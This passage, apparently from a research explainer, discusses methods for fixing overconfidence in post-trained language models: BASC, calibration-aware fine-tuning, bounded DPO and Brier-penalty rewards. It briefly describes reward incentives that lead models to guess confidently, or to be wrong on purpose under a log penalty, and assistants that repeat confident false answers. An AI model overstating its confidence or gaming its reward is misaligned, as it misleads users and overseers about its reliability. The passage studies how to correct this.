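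Including the reasoning makes the score mainly a measure of how predictable the text is to the base model. On the factual and science questions, the average response was between about 530 and 1,740 tokens long, and most of those tokens are ordinary words that carry little information about whether the answer is right. Wrong responses may be more predictable than right ones if a model that is stuck repeats itself, though the study didn't test this. Zollo and colleagues add that post-training gives a reasoning model abilities and a writing style that its base model doesn't have, so the base model is scoring unfamiliar text.

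The one partial exception was WebQuestions, where scores for the whole response had a lower calibration error than agreement (0.136 against 0.204). But their AUROC was 0.43, compared with 0.72 for agreement, so they were closer to the average accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

This comparison has limits. Measuring agreement among 100 samples takes far more compute than one pass through a base model, and Zollo and colleagues were arguing for a rival method. They also tested only the base models' raw scores, not BaseCal's projection or a temperature fitted on agreed answers. Still, the AUROCs are low enough that a better temperature wouldn't help.

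### Learning from pairs of answers

The rival method, BASC (binary agreement for self-consistency calibration), avoids most of the sampling. It samples two answers to each of a few hundred questions and records whether they agree. A single pair gives little information about its question, so BASC pools the pairs. If the answers agree 60% of the time on questions where the model's token probability is around 0.9, BASC reports 60% confidence for any new answer with a token probability of about 0.9. The user then needs only one response to each new question.

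Across 36 combinations of model and test, this method lowered the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 but hardly changed AUROC. A second version also trains a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict agreement, using five responses per question. Its ECE was 0.084, and it raised AUROC from 0.655 to 0.708. Measuring agreement among 100 samples gave an AUROC of 0.836, so a large part of the useful information appears only when the model answers repeatedly.

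BASC learns how consistent an answer is, but consistent answers can be wrong. When an assistant answered a question wrongly with at least 95% confidence, Huang and colleagues asked it the same question ten more times. In 68.4% of cases, the assistant kept giving the same false answer. Variation among the samples also predicted errors poorly in these assistants, with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.78 in the base models.

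That is far below the 0.81 to 0.85 that Zollo and colleagues measured. The difference may come from reasoning, which gives a model more chances to reach different answers, and from Huang and colleagues' focus on confident errors, where there is little variation to detect. For direct answers of this kind, post-training may have destroyed information that repeated sampling could otherwise reveal.

### Retraining the assistant

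Developers can also change the model itself. Xiao et al. attribute the overconfidence of aligned models to preference collapse. They used supervised fine-tuning to train four assistants on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the usual cross-entropy loss computed only on the correct letter. He et al. had made a Llama model overconfident with the same loss, but they trained it on an easier task than the one they tested it on. Xiao et al. drew their training and test questions from the same three benchmarks.

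The treatment lowered ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. ECE also fell in all four models on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training. When GPT-4 judged responses to ordinary prompts, it preferred the treated version for two of the models and the original for the other two, so the assistants seem to have kept most of their usefulness.

These ECEs cover only the top answer. Xiao and colleagues also report an ECE averaged over all four options. On that measure, temperature scaling beat their fine-tuning method in all four models on the benchmarks used for training. For the Olmo 2 assistant, the error was 0.036 with temperature scaling and 0.080 with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was better calibrated about the answer it chose but worse about the alternatives.

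A variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised the Tülu assistant's accuracy on the same benchmarks from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only about two points, so most of the gain was specific to those benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during preference training by limiting how far DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Their bounded version uses the loss

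$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right),$$

where Δ is again the shift in log-odds since training began, *H* is the entropy of the starting model's prediction and |*V*| is the size of its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling *M*, the pair stops influencing training. The ceiling is 3.8 if the starting model is certain and falls to 1.4 if it has no idea.

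With the common β of 0.1, even a ceiling of 1.4 lets training change the odds between two responses by a factor of about a million, so it is not surprising that one epoch of bounded DPO produced only about 2% to 11% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. The reduction was larger after eight epochs on a Mistral assistant, where Huang and colleagues counted 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling, 35.3% fewer than with ordinary DPO. Accuracy didn't fall.

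But the assistant had started with 1,615 confident errors, so even this was only a small improvement. ECE also kept rising under the bounded loss, from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten. The method limits further harm from long preference training but does very little to restore calibration.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.3 and "I don't know" gets 0, so the model learns to guess. If it also states a confidence, the reward is the same whether it says 30% or 100%.

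Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states after reasoning, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

For an answer whose true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its probability of being right, *p*. With a 30% chance of being right, it scores 0.09 on average if it states 30%, 0.05 if it states 50% and −0.40 if it states 100%. Guessing still scores slightly better than declining to answer, but the model now has to state low confidence to get the most from a guess. When *q* = *p*, the average score is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

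Not every proper scoring rule has that last property. With a logarithmic penalty, a guess with an honest 30% confidence would earn −0.31 on average, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' early success in training GPT-3 to state percentages. Both groups trained the stated number itself, so their results don't imply that the token probabilities became calibrated too.

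A model can also do well on such training without learning to detect all its errors. Yax and colleagues (September 2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy and found that the models had partly learned to track how consistent their answers were. Consistency is a reasonable clue to accuracy, but it can't be used to detect errors that a model makes every time, such as those Huang and colleagues' assistants kept repeating.

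### What outsiders can repair

Most of these repairs need access that users of closed models don't have:

| Repair | Known answers needed | Access needed | Possible on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature scaling | Yes | Token probabilities | If the provider returns them |
| DACA | No | Token probabilities and any suitable base model | If the provider returns them |
| SupportCal | No | Token probabilities, the model's own base version and other base models | No |
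| BaseCal, scoring | No | The model's own base version | No |
| BaseCal projection, Dual-Align | No | Weights of the assistant and its base model | No |
| BASC with an outside model | No | Repeated text answers | Yes |
| Recalibrating stated confidence | Yes | Text | Yes |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Yes | Weights | No |
| Bounded DPO | No, but preference pairs | Weights | No |
| Scoring-rule reward | Yes | Weights | No |

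Tan and colleagues scored each assistant's answers only with that assistant's own base model. An outsider could use an unrelated open base model to score the text of a closed model's answers, but Tan and colleagues did not test this. DACA worked on GPT-4o with an unrelated base model, but it depends on token probabilities, which OpenAI and Google no longer return for their strongest models.

For those models, BASC is the most practical repair that needs no known answers. Zollo and colleagues tested a version that feeds the question and response to a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, instead of using the original model's internal state. Its average ECE was 0.083, practically the same as with internal access, although they tested it only on open models treated as if they were closed. Calibration used about 1,400 responses, which would cost about $28 at 500 tokens each and Claude Fable 5.2's price.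 The user would still need some questions with known answers to check that consistency correlates with accuracy on their subject.
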